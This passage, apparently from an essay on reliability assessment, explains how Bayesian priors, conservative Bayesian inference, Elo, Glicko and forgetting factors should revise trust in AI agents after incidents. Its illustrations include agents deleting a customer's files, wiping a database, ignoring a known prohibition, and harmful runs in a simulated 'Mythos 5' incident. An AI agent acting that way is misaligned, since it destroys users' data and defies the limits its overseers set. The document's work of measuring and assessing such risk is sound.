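Values of 0.5 and 1 for a are common defaults for assessors who don't want to claim much prior knowledge, and the flat prior in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. Glicko similarly gives new players a large starting rating deviation. With either default for a, the first incident should move the estimate a long way. An assessor who wants it to move the estimate by only 10% needs a prior equivalent to ten incidents, and should be able to say what evidence that prior is based on.

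### Sound or flawed

A gamma prior spreads belief smoothly over all possible incident rates. Sometimes an assessor has a more specific worry, that the system either contains a serious flaw or doesn't. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an agent is sound and averages one incident per 10 million tasks, and a 5% chance that it is flawed and averages one per 10,000. Suppose the agent then has one incident in its first 10,000 tasks.

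A flawed agent has a 36.8% chance of exactly one incident in 10,000 tasks, and a sound agent has a 0.1% chance. The likelihood ratio of about 368 raises the odds that the agent is flawed from 1:19 to about 19:1, so the probability that it is sound falls from 95% to about 5%. If the incident comes at the end of the 10,000 tasks, it raises the estimated incident rate nearly 50-fold, compared with threefold under a gamma prior with a = 0.5.

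Trust can also return quickly under this prior. A flawed agent would soon have another incident, so about 59,000 more clean tasks bring the probability that the agent is sound back to 95%.

The clean record also has a different effect here than under a gamma prior. If the agent completes 100,000 tasks before its first incident, the assessor will already have nearly ruled out the flaw, since a flawed agent would probably have had about ten incidents by then. The incident raises the probability of a flaw to only about 0.2%, so the assessor can attribute the incident to chance.

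The assessor should be suspicious of that conclusion. One incident in 100,000 tasks has about a 1% chance with a sound agent and a 0.05% chance with a flawed one. Neither hypothesis fits well, so the assessor should add a third, most obviously an agent with an incident rate between the two, which the prior excluded. The two-hypothesis prior gives an estimate of about one incident per 3 million tasks, while a flat gamma prior gives one per 50,000.

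The two-hypothesis prior fits when one identifiable fault would cause frequent incidents if present. For example, an agent may be missing a permission check, or a repair may have failed. The gamma prior is better when incidents have many unrelated causes, because incident rates then vary continuously across systems. Many AI systems need a mixture, with some probability of a particular flaw and a gamma prior for all other causes.

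Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults, but weak evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. This supports a prior that assigns a separate probability to the system being sound. But if "sound" means free of faults, a single failure reduces that probability to zero. The opposite mistake is to give soundness a probability of 100% while allowing sound systems a few incidents, because then no number of incidents can count as evidence of a flaw.

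### The least favourable prior

Both kinds of prior require assessors to state more than they probably know. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but no idea how to spread the other 10% over the possible rates. A gamma curve would determine that spread, but it would be chosen for mathematical convenience. With so few failures, the answer could depend heavily on that choice.

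In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they are prepared to defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives once updated on the evidence. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and colleagues set out the method in 2011 for conventional safety-critical software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to systems that have already had failures and applied it to self-driving cars.

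Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor is also certain that the rate can't be below one death per million billion miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is. The goal is to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

If the car has had no fatal accidents, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at a hundredth of the human rate and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A clean record gives the least possible support to a good car that is only just good enough, and it is hardest to use against a bad car that is only just too dangerous. The assessor's odds begin at 9:1 and need to reach 19:1, so the clean record has to multiply them by about 2.1. The distance required is

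miles = ln(19/9) / (human rate − target rate)

This comes to 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles. CBI can therefore require more or fewer miles than the rule of three, depending on how much confidence the assessor can justify beforehand.

A fatal accident changes which prior is least favourable. The 90% now moves to the lowest rate the assessor allowed, because a death is the strongest evidence against a rate that low. Under the formula from Zhao and colleagues, one death raises the distance required to support the same claim from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. With a flat prior, the distance rises only from 275 million to about 435 million. The assessor's strong initial confidence therefore reduces the driving required with no deaths, but greatly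 increases the extra driving required after the first one.

The result depends on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. If that rate were a thousand times higher, the car would need about 920 million miles instead of 1.56 billion. If it were zero, no distance would be enough. The distances soon become impractical as deaths increase. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after 43 deaths, supporting a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 79 billion miles under CBI and 6.4 billion under a flat prior.

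The same calculation works for an AI agent. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its agent has at most one incident per million tasks, and wants to be 95% confident that it has at most one per 100,000. It needs about 83,000 tasks without an incident, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. If the agent then has an incident, and the company can't rule out a rate as low as one per billion, the total required rises to about a million tasks.

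Leaving out the type of failure can make an assessment far too optimistic, even though the omission may look cautious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that fails once after a long clean record, either by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the assessor still thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make this kind of error, no amount of clean running restores 95% confidence. If the assessor has evidence that even good monitors occasionally make both kinds of error, a finite amount is enough, but it can still be a thousand times more than an assessor who recorded only "one failure" would require.

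Doubts about independence also limit what a clean record can show. When Salako and Muhammad allow for the possibility that outcomes are related, the confidence CBI guarantees rises at first as the clean record grows, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes could simply mean that conditions have stayed easy.

### Is it too pessimistic?

One objection to conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is that it demands more evidence than almost any system could provide. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures that seem to support this objection. Suppose that software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 clean requests are enough. If the assessor commits only to a rough three-part summary of that prior, CBI requires between 39,000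 and 47,000. After one failure, the flat prior requires 9,229 requests in total, and CBI requires between 52,000 and 63,000. If the assessor commits to even less, a single failure can permanently reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, however well the software performs afterwards.

Salako and Muhammad reply that a result of zero means nothing the assessor has put forward rules out a very unreliable system, and the remedy is to collect evidence that does. Zhao and colleagues add that the method isn't always demanding, as the 69 million miles show. Modest targets require little driving. If engineers are 90% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 miles, they need fewer than 1,000 clean miles to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Developers can also start with a small deployment and expand it as the clean record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out this approach for self-driving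 cars in 2022.

The reply is convincing when a developer is asking for permission to do something new, because it is reasonable to ask whether the developer's claim holds up under the most sceptical reading of the evidence. It is less convincing when a regulator is deciding whether to withdraw a system that people already use. The regulator has to weigh the risk of keeping an unsafe system against the risk of removing a safe one, and CBI protects only against the first. The regulator therefore also needs a best estimate, from a gamma or two-hypothesis prior that someone is willing to defend.

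An assessor also can't reuse one worst-case prior as a general-purpose cautious estimate, because which prior is worst depends on the question as well as the evidence. Zhao and colleagues took the worst-case prior for the expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence that the rate was below a limit. The result was too optimistic. It was also too optimistic when they used the worst-case prior for that confidence to calculate the expected failure rate.

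## How large each revision should be: Elo and Glicko

Once an assessor has chosen a prior, Bayes' rule determines the size of every later revision, but the assessor must track a whole distribution of possible incident rates. Rating systems need only one or two numbers per player and a short formula. Arpad Elo devised the best-known one, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960, and Mark Glickman created Glicko in 1995 to improve on it. A federation using Elo decides in advance how far a surprising result should move a rating, whereas under Glicko that depends on how much the federation already knows about the player.

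### Elo's formula

Elo begins with a prediction, which depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points to 0.91. After the game,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

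K is the step size, and no single game can move a rating by more than K points. K usually ranges from 10 to 30, according to *A Discrete Evolutionary Model for Chess Players' Ratings* (2011).

To rate safety, an assessor can treat the AI system as one player and each task or attack as its opponent. The system wins if it handles the task safely and loses if it has an incident. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) explains that the chess website Lichess rates its puzzles this way, counting each puzzle as an opponent that wins when the user fails to solve it. *DataTrace* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that solve computer-generated tasks.

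The table shows what happens to a system rated 2000 when K is 20.

| Task's rating | Expected chance of safe behaviour | Points gained if safe | Points lost if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 19.98 |
| 1600 | 90.9% | 1.8 | 18.2 |
| 2000 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 2400 | 9.1% | 18.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that deletes a customer's files when asked to rename one has failed an easy task and loses nearly the full 20 points. An agent that gives in to a skilled attacker after hours of pressure may lose only two, because most agents would have given in too.

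This also means that a system with a bad record loses few points when it fails again. If ratings matched the results of Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 would be expected to act safely in 20% of runs and a newer model in 70%. One more harmful run would then lower Mythos 5's rating by four points and the newer model's by 14. The smaller drop would not be lenient, since Mythos 5's rating would already be almost 390 points below the newer model's.

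All of this requires a rating for the task, and *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that Elo has no built-in way to represent which task a player faced. If the assessor re-rates tasks after every result, each incident raises the task's difficulty rating as well as lowering the system's safety rating, so the system loses fewer points when it fails the same task again. The assessor can avoid this by setting each task's rating from other systems' results and then keeping it fixed.

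### Sharp falls and slow recoveries

Suppose a system should behave safely with probability p. A safe result raises its rating by K × (1 − p), and an unsafe one lowers it by K × p. The fall is therefore larger than the rise by a factor of

p / (1 − p)

If the system is expected to succeed 50% of the time, a failure and a success move its rating equally far. At 99%, a failure moves the rating 99 times as far as a success, and at 99.9%, 999 times as far.

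A system that behaves safely 99.9% of the time will, on average, have one failure and 999 successes in 1,000 tasks. If its rating is accurate, the successes add 0.02 points each, or 19.98 in total, and the failure takes away 19.98, so the rating ends up where it began. The scheme therefore does count months of good work, though a developer might complain that it ignores them and punishes one mistake. Trust that falls sharply and recovers slowly is not, by itself, evidence that the assessor is biased. The same reasoning explains why it took 12 quiet weeks to cancel one bad week in the earlier example with Bayes' rule.

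After the failure, the system needs about 940 safe tasks in a row to regain its old rating. This is slightly fewer than 999 because the lower rating makes each safe result a little more surprising, so each one raises the rating a little more.

Designers can also deliberately use different values of K for successes and failures. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) describes a variant of Elo for rating students that uses one K for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. If an assessor of AI systems made K twice as large for failures, the rating would keep falling until the predicted odds of failure were twice the true odds, and would then hover there however much evidence came in. A cautious assessor would do better to keep the estimate accurate and suspend the system at a lower predicted risk. Comparing the number of predicted failures with the number that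 happened can reveal this kind of bias.

### What a choice of K assumes

A fall of 20 points looks dramatic beside gains of 0.02, but it barely changes the forecast. The predicted chance of failure on the same task rises from 0.1% to about 0.112%. When failures are rare, each one multiplies the predicted failure rate by roughly

10^(K/400)

The corresponding multiplier for a gamma prior with pseudo-count *a* is (a + 1)/a. A K of 20 has the same effect as a pseudo-count of about eight incidents. The usual chess range of 10 to 30 corresponds to pseudo-counts from about 17 down to about five. K would have to be about 120 to double the estimated failure rate after one incident, as a pseudo-count of 1 does.

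An assessor who borrowed K from chess would therefore be assuming that they already knew a new AI system very well. Suppose the system's real failure rate is 1%, but its rating implies 0.1%. With K at 20, the system would complete about 1,900 tasks and have about 19 incidents before the predicted rate reached even 0.5%.

A larger K corrects such mistakes sooner but makes the rating noisier. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) shows that, when K is small, the long-run error in a rating grows roughly with the square root of K. For a system facing tasks of known difficulty, increasing K from 20 to 80 makes the rating respond four times as fast but raises the typical error from about 42 points to about 83.

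The noise matters most to anyone who acts when a rating crosses a threshold. *On the Probability of Magnus Carlsen reaching 2900* (2022) estimates that Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, had a 4.5% chance of reaching that rating within his next 200 games under the existing rules, which give top players a K of 10. Raising K to 15 increased the chance to 18%, though he would have been playing no better. If a regulator suspended AI systems whose ratings fell below some threshold, a larger K would likewise cause more safe systems to be suspended through bad luck.

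With a fixed K, the order of results matters too. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), whose tests of AI agents include chess, warns that a run of very strong opponents early on can lower a rating and make it hard to recover. It therefore shuffles each agent's 300 games into 1,000 random orders and reports the average final rating. Under a gamma prior, order makes no difference because only the totals count. Ignoring order is right for a system that never changes, but if the system may have changed, recent results deserve more weight and shuffling would lose information.

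### Glicko's rating deviation

According to Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. A newcomer with three games and a veteran with 3,000 may have the same rating, but one loss is much stronger evidence that the newcomer's rating is wrong than that the veteran's is.

Glicko therefore stores a second number, the rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of the federation's estimate of a player's strength. A player rated 1500 with a deviation of 50 probably has a true strength between about 1400 and 1600. With a deviation of 350, the usual value for a newcomer, the range is about 800 to 2200.

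Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas, together with an adjustment for playing White that has no counterpart here. The calculation starts with a constant that converts rating points into natural logarithms of odds:

q = ln 10 / 400 ≈ 0.00576

A weight, g, then discounts the result if the opponent's own strength is uncertain:

g = 1 / √(1 + 3 × q² × opponent's RD² / π²)

The expected score, E, follows Elo's formula with the rating gap multiplied by g:

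E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (rating − opponent's rating) / 400))

The next quantity, d², measures how noisy the result is as evidence about the player's strength:

1/d² = q² × g² × E × (1 − E)

The new deviation combines what the federation knew before with what it has just learned:

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

The new rating is then

new rating = old rating + q × (new RD)² × g × (result − E)

If the player plays several games in one rating period, the federation adds up the games' contributions to 1/d² and to the last term of the rating formula.

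When a player loses to an equally rated opponent whose strength is known exactly, g is 1, E is 0.5 and d is about 347. If the player's deviation is 350, it falls to 247 and the rating drops by 175 points. If the deviation is 50, it stays almost the same and the rating drops by only seven points. The same result therefore moves the first rating 25 times as far as the second, without anyone having to choose a K for either player.

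The step also shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the newcomer loses to the same opponent again in the next period, the second loss lowers the newcomer's rating by only about 67 points. The drop is smaller because the federation now knows more about the player and also expected the loss.

Programmers check their versions of Glicko against an example that Glickman published, whose inputs appear in a test file on the software platform gno.land. A player rated 1500 with a deviation of 200 has three games in one period:

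| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | Result | Weight g | Expected score | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | Win | 0.996 | 0.639 | +47 |
| 1550 | 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −54 |
| 1700 | 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −29 |

The new rating is 1464 and the new deviation is 151.4. The second loss lowers the rating about half as much as the first, partly because the opponent was stronger and partly because their rating was very uncertain.

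The weight g is useful for AI tests whose difficulty nobody has measured. ICCF (2025), the correspondence chess federation, explains in its rating rules that a result against an opponent with few rated games should not change a player's rating much. Failing a new test should also count for less than failing a well-calibrated one. A system with a deviation of 50 drops seven points when it loses to an evenly matched opponent whose deviation is zero, but under five points if the opponent's deviation is 350.

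When a system fails on a task that it should handle safely 99.9% of the time, a deviation of 350 lowers its rating by about 700 points and raises the predicted failure rate on that task from 0.1% to 5.4%. The jump is large because the assessor knew little beforehand, and any rate between about 1 in 52,000 and 1 in 20 was plausible. With a deviation of 50, the rating falls by 14 points and the predicted rate rises only to about 0.109%. An assessor should have to justify a deviation of 50 in the same way as a prior worth 12 incidents, because the two have much the same effect.

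Ratings Central's *Examples of Point Changes* gives similar figures from a working system for table tennis, on a different scale. A player rated 1500 who beats one rated 2500 gains 577 points if the winner's deviation is 200, but only 13 if it is 30. If the lower-rated player loses, as expected, their rating stays the same after rounding at either deviation.

### The Kalman filter

Glicko is one application of a more general method. Engineers use the Kalman filter to track things they can't observe directly, such as an aircraft's position from imprecise radar readings. For each new reading, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it, and the share is

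step size = uncertainty about the system / (uncertainty about the system + noise in the observation)

Both quantities are variances, or squared standard deviations. If they are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the reading. If the reading's variance is much larger, the estimate hardly moves.

Glicko's figures fit this formula. A loss to an equal opponent is like a reading 347 points below the player's current rating, with a standard deviation of 347. For a player with a deviation of 350, the step size is 350² / (350² + 347²), or about 0.50, which gives the drop of roughly 175 points calculated above. For a player with a deviation of 50, the step size is about 0.02, which gives the seven points.

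Glickman (1993), in *Paired Comparison Models with Time-Varying Parameters*, described an early version of these methods as closely related to the Kalman filter. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, show that Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed for Xbox games, can all be treated as simplified forms of the Kalman filter. In their derivation, Elo's K stands for the variance of the estimate, so K should shrink as a player plays more games. A federation that keeps K fixed is in effect assuming that its estimates of players' skill never become more certain. That assumption may matter little when results are very noisy, since simple fixed-step rules predicted about as well under those conditions in their tests.

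A player's skill may change between games, just as an aircraft moves between readings. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) therefore divides each update into two steps, first allowing for any change since the last result and then updating on the new one. Glicko handles the first step by increasing the deviation as time passes, and Glicko-2 adds a measure of volatility, or how much a player's true skill tends to fluctuate.

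Under the formula, an assessor can justify revising trust sharply after an incident if little was known about the system beforehand or if the incident is unusually clear evidence. For example, a deletion is clearer evidence when logs show that the agent understood a prohibition and ignored it than when the deletion is unexplained. A developer who objects to a large revision should be able to say whether the assessor has overestimated the prior uncertainty about the system or the clarity of the evidence.

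### A cautious score

TrueSkill also keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each player, and extends the method to teams and to games with many players. For its leaderboards, Xbox Live published a deliberately low figure:

published score = mean − 3 × standard deviation

A player's true skill is very probably higher than this score. A newcomer who has won a few games by luck can't rank first, because the large standard deviation keeps the score low.

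The idea suits permissions for AI systems because it requires a new system to earn trust through use. But a cautious score can rise after a bad result. If the newcomer in the Glicko example began with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 350, the cautious score would be 450. After a loss to an equal opponent, the rating would fall to 1325, but the deviation would fall to 247, so the score would rise to about 585. The score would rise because the loss ruled out the very low ratings that had held it down.

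A system that failed a difficult safety test could gain permissions in the same way. A failure on an easy task would not have this effect, because it lowers the rating by hundreds of points and leaves the deviation almost unchanged. An assessor who uses a cautious score should publish the rating beside it, so that everyone can see which has changed.

### Where AI systems differ from chess players

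Chess ratings are relative. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates AI models separately at ten games and sets the lowest-rated model in each game to zero. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1648 and GPT-6 Astra 1437, which implies an expected score of about 77% for Gemini against GPT-6 Astra. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any predictions. Similarly, if an assessor rated models by comparing their safety with one another, the ratings would stay the same if every model became more dangerous by the same amount.

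Rating AI systems against a fixed set of tasks solves part of this problem, because a gap of 1,200 points then implies a specific failure rate on a specific task. According to *DataTrace*, ratings of different models are directly comparable only when the models have the same tasks, tools, prompt, budget and starting rating. To forecast incidents in a hospital, an assessor must still convert the rating into a failure rate for the tasks the hospital will give the system.

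Tests with uncertain results are also far more informative than routine work, because the quantity E × (1 − E) in Glicko's formula is largest when both results are equally likely. One test that a system has an even chance of passing gives an assessor as much information about its rating as 250 tasks that it should handle safely 99.9% of the time. *ChessArena* (2025), which rates language models at chess, chooses opponents with similar, well-established ratings and can bring a new player's deviation below 100 within about 30 games. Lowering the deviation from 350 to 100 with routine tasks at 99.9% would take about 2,800 tasks.

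One could make up for this by rating the system on hard tests and using that rating to predict how often it will fail at easy work. The prediction depends on the assumed link between rating gaps and probabilities, which *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) calls Elo's crucial assumption and questions. Elo himself used a normal distribution, while most modern versions use the logistic curve given above. For a gap of 200 points, both put the stronger player's expected score at 76%. For a gap of 1,200 points, the logistic curve predicts one failure in 1,000 and the normal distribution about one in 90,000. Chess federations have little reason to care which is right, because players so far apart seldom meet. For AI safety, the difference could determine whether a system is fit to use, and hard tests alone can't show which curve is right.

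Researchers have begun fitting such curves to safety tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test item's difficulty from the pattern of safe and unsafe answers. The resulting scale separates models that ordinary percentages bunch together. On one benchmark in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean failure rates of 4.3% and 0.1%, which are about 660 points apart on Elo's scale.

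The same research shows that Elo is too simple for safety tests, because it assumes that all tasks are equally good at telling strong players from weak ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks to estimate how well each item separates strong models from weak ones, which is called its discrimination. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Since the information from an item grows with the square of its discrimination, some items can give a hundred times as much information as others of suitable difficulty. An incident on one of these highly informative items should move a rating much further than Elo would allow.

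They also found that no single safety ability could summarise the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so a model's record of refusing harmful requests did little to predict whether it would tell the truth. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so "safe" answers on different benchmarks could move a combined rating in opposite directions.

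With a single rating, good results on one hazard would hide a failure on another. Suppose an agent passes thousands of tests for offensive language and then wipes a database. The tests would have reduced its rating deviation, so the incident would barely lower its overall rating. If each hazard had its own rating, the deviation for database work would still be large, and the incident would sharply lower that rating without changing the one for language.

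## Allowing for a system that changes

Updating a gamma prior gives a task from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, which is right only if the system hasn't changed. AI systems rarely stay the same for that long. The developer may release a new version of the model, and the company running an agent may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to a payment system. The users may change too. For example, a tool built for engineers may spread to the sales team, who ask for different things and check the results less carefully. Each of these changes makes the old record less useful for predicting the next incident, though it usually still has some value.

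Some changes happen on a known date, such as the release of a new version, so an assessor can add uncertainty that day and ask for new tests. Other changes are hidden. A provider may alter a model without telling its customers, or attackers may discover a technique that would always have worked. The assessor can't respond to these changes when they happen, and so has to allow for the possibility in advance.

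### The chance of a hidden change

In the earlier example, safe agents have an incident in 2% of weeks and unsafe ones in 20%. Suppose a safe agent also has a 1% chance each week of becoming unsafe without anyone noticing. Each week, the company first moves 1% of the probability it had assigned to "safe" to "unsafe", then applies Bayes' rule to the week's result.

If agents never changed, two years of quiet weeks would reduce the probability that an agent is unsafe from 10% to less than one in ten billion, and an incident after that would barely raise it. With a 1% weekly chance of change, the probability never falls below about 4.5%, because at that point a quiet week only offsets the risk of a new change. An incident then raises it to about 37%. The clean record still helps the agent, since the same incident in its first week would have raised the probability to about 55%.

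### How Glicko widens the deviation

Glicko allows for hidden change by increasing every player's rating deviation as time passes:

new deviation² = old deviation² + c² × t

Here t is the number of rating periods and c is the typical drift in a player's strength over one period, in rating points. The deviation stops growing at a newcomer's 350. To choose c, a federation can decide how long it takes for an inactive player's record to become worthless. If a deviation of 50 should grow to 350 in 100 periods, then

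c = √((350² − 50²) / 100) ≈ 34.6

The table shows how this affects a player's next loss to an equally rated opponent whose strength is known exactly.

| Periods without a game | Deviation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 1 | 61 | 10 |
| 10 | 120 | 37 |
| 25 | 180 | 74 |
| 100 | 350 | 175 |

The rating itself doesn't change during the absence. The federation assumes only that it knows less about the player, not that the player has become weaker.

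An active player's deviation grows in the same way between periods, so it settles at the level where each period's results remove as much uncertainty as the passing time adds. With c at 34.6, if a system handles 1,000 tasks per period, each with a 99.9% chance of safe behaviour, its deviation can't fall below about 74. One more incident than expected will therefore raise its estimated failure rate by about a fifth, however long its record.

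When a change has a known date, an assessor can use the same formula and add the extra variance all at once. If new versions typically differ from old ones by 100 points, a deviation of 50 becomes √(50² + 100²), or about 112, on the day of the release.

### Glicko-2's volatility

A single value of c treats all players as equally changeable. Glickman (2001) objected in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* that models with a fixed variance do not account for sudden changes in ability. Glicko-2 therefore replaces c with a separate volatility for each player. According to Lichess, volatility is high for players with erratic results and low for consistent players.

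The calculation uses the player's rating, deviation and volatility at the start of the period, and the period's results. It first divides the deviation by 173.7178 to convert it from rating points to natural log-odds. On this scale, the deviation is φ and the volatility is σ. New players usually start with a volatility of 0.06, equivalent to a drift of about 10 rating points per period.

The next quantity measures how noisy the period's results are, using Glicko's weight g and expected score E for each game:

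v = 1 / sum of g² × E × (1 − E)

The results alone then suggest that the rating is wrong by

Δ = v × sum of g × (result − E)

Some error is normal. The federation never knew the player's exact strength (φ²), luck affects results (v), and the player may have drifted by the usual amount (σ²). If Δ² is larger than these three combined, the volatility rises, and if it is smaller, the volatility falls. The new volatility, σ′, is the value that satisfies

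ln(σ′² / σ²) = τ² × σ′² × (Δ² − φ² − v − σ′²) / (2 × (φ² + v + σ′²)²)

Because σ′ appears on both sides of the equation, a program has to find it by successive approximation. The program then widens the deviation to √(φ² + σ′²) and does the usual Glicko update.

The constant τ limits how fast volatility can change. A comment in the code of gno.land's *glicko2.gno* recommends values between 0.3 and 1.2, and explains that small values prevent enormous rating changes after very improbable results. This precaution is sensible in chess, but in safety work a very improbable result is often the incident the assessor most needs to take seriously.

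In practice, volatility hardly changes over one period, even with a large τ. R Documentation's *glicko2* includes Glickman's example of a player with a win and two losses, a starting volatility of 0.06, and τ set to 0.5. The new volatility is 0.05999, because the results were well within the expected range. Ten straight losses to equal opponents would be far more surprising for a player with a deviation of 50, but they would raise volatility only to 0.0602, or to 0.0612 if τ were 1.2. If an AI system with the same deviation has one incident in 100 tasks that it should handle safely 99.9% of the time, its volatility rises to 0.06001.

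Volatility builds up only over many periods of surprising results, and incident data rarely include that many. The documentation for glicko2.ts, a free program that calculates these ratings, quotes Glickman's advice that each player should average at least 10 to 15 games per rating period. One evenly matched game is as informative as 250 tasks with a 99.9% chance of safe behaviour, so a comparable period for an AI system would contain 2,500 to 3,750 such tasks and about three incidents. For a system with one incident per 100,000 tasks, the period would contain at least 250,000 tasks, and the developer might release several new versions in that time.

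### Setting the rate of change

Glickman later designed a simpler rule for Glicko-Boost. If a player's score in a month is more than 1.96 standard deviations better than expected, the federation increases the player's deviation and recalculates the rating. In Glickman's example, a player rated 2075 does so well that their deviation rises from 120 to 153, and their new rating is 2330 instead of about 2265.

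An assessor of AI systems would want the rule to apply after unusually bad results rather than unusually good ones. But its threshold assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, an assumption that fails when incidents are rare. If a system fails on 0.1% of tasks, one incident in 100 tasks is 2.8 standard deviations worse than expected, yet about 10% of 100-task periods will contain at least one incident even if the system hasn't changed. The rule would therefore widen the deviation four times as often as Glickman intended.

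The alternative is to set the rate of change by judgement and state it. The result can depend heavily on the rate chosen. The earlier example assumed a 1% weekly chance of a hidden change. If that chance were 0.1%, an incident after a long clean record would raise the probability that the agent is unsafe to only about 5%. If the weekly chance were 5%, the same incident would raise that probability to about 79%. An assessor who can't defend one value should report the results for several.

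Assessors can also estimate the rate of change by pooling data from many systems. Duffield and colleagues do this for players by choosing the rate that makes everyone's results most probable, usually assuming that all players change at the same rate. Glickman fitted the settings of Glicko-Boost to 132 months of chess results, and let stronger players' deviations grow slightly more slowly because their strength tends to be more stable.

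A regulator could give the same fixed tests to successive versions of several developers' AI models and measure how much their ratings change. It would have to subtract the test noise. Suppose the ratings of successive versions differ by 120 points on average (as a root mean square), and noise gives each rating a standard deviation of 50. Noise then accounts for 2 × 50² of the mean squared difference of 120², which leaves a real change of about 97 points.

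Pooling is better than estimating a separate volatility from one system's two or three incidents. But it assumes that the next release will be like earlier ones, which the assessor has reason to doubt if the developer has just adopted a new training method.

### Forgetting old evidence

Reputation systems for online markets often deal with change by giving old evidence less weight. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) count r good outcomes and s bad ones and estimate the expected success rate as (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), the formula that Herd and colleagues use for driving conditions. They also let a partly good outcome add a fraction to each count, and can give extra weight to expensive transactions or to feedback from people with good reputations.

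Before adding each period's outcomes, the system multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1:

new r = λ × old r + good outcomes in this period

The system discounts past outcomes, both good and bad, by a factor λ each period. All periods count equally when λ is 1, and only the latest counts when λ is 0. Suppose a seller has 25 good transactions and then only bad ones. If λ is 0.9 per transaction, seven bad ones bring the expected success rate below 50%. Without discounting, it would take 26.

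With λ at 0.95 a week, evidence has a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 weeks. The cost is a cap on the trust that a system can earn. The weights of all past weeks add up to

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

Ten years without an incident therefore count as no more than 20 weeks of evidence. If the assessor records one outcome per week, the estimated chance of an incident next week cannot fall below 1 in 22. Without forgetting, two years without an incident would lower it to 1 in 106.

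The cap matters most for systems that need very low incident rates. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks a week can never have a record worth more than 200,000 tasks, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on its incident rate can't fall below about 1 in 67,000. To support a bound of 1 in a million, the assessor would need a factor of about 0.9967. But the half-life would then be four years, and the developer would probably replace the model several times in that period.

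ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out when forgetting older results improves predictions. Their example is a system that moves at random between four hidden states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. If the system never changes state, forgetting only loses information. If it changes state more than half the time, forgetting doesn't help either, because recent results are a poor guide to the next one.

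Forgetting works best for systems that change occasionally, but its accuracy then depends heavily on the factor chosen. Suppose the system has a 99% chance of staying in the same state after each interaction. The formula that ElSalamouny and colleagues derive gives a typical error of about 14 percentage points with a factor of 0.85, 28 with a factor of 0.99, and 38 without forgetting. They found no established method for choosing the factor in practice.

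Their four states also differ so much that a few results are enough to tell them apart. An AI agent's hidden states might instead have incident rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 tasks. A factor low enough to detect the change quickly would leave too little evidence to show that the agent was ever in the better state.

A forgetting factor also reduces the weight of past incidents. At 0.95 a week, an incident keeps only 7% of its weight after a year, even if nobody has found out why it happened. If the factor applies to calendar weeks, a developer could switch off an unsafe agent and wait for its record to fade. The assessor can prevent this by applying the factor per task, but will then miss changes in the agent's surroundings while it is idle. The explicit model of hidden change handles waiting better because it specifies what might have changed and in which direction. In the example above,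 waiting only increases the chance that the agent is unsafe.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

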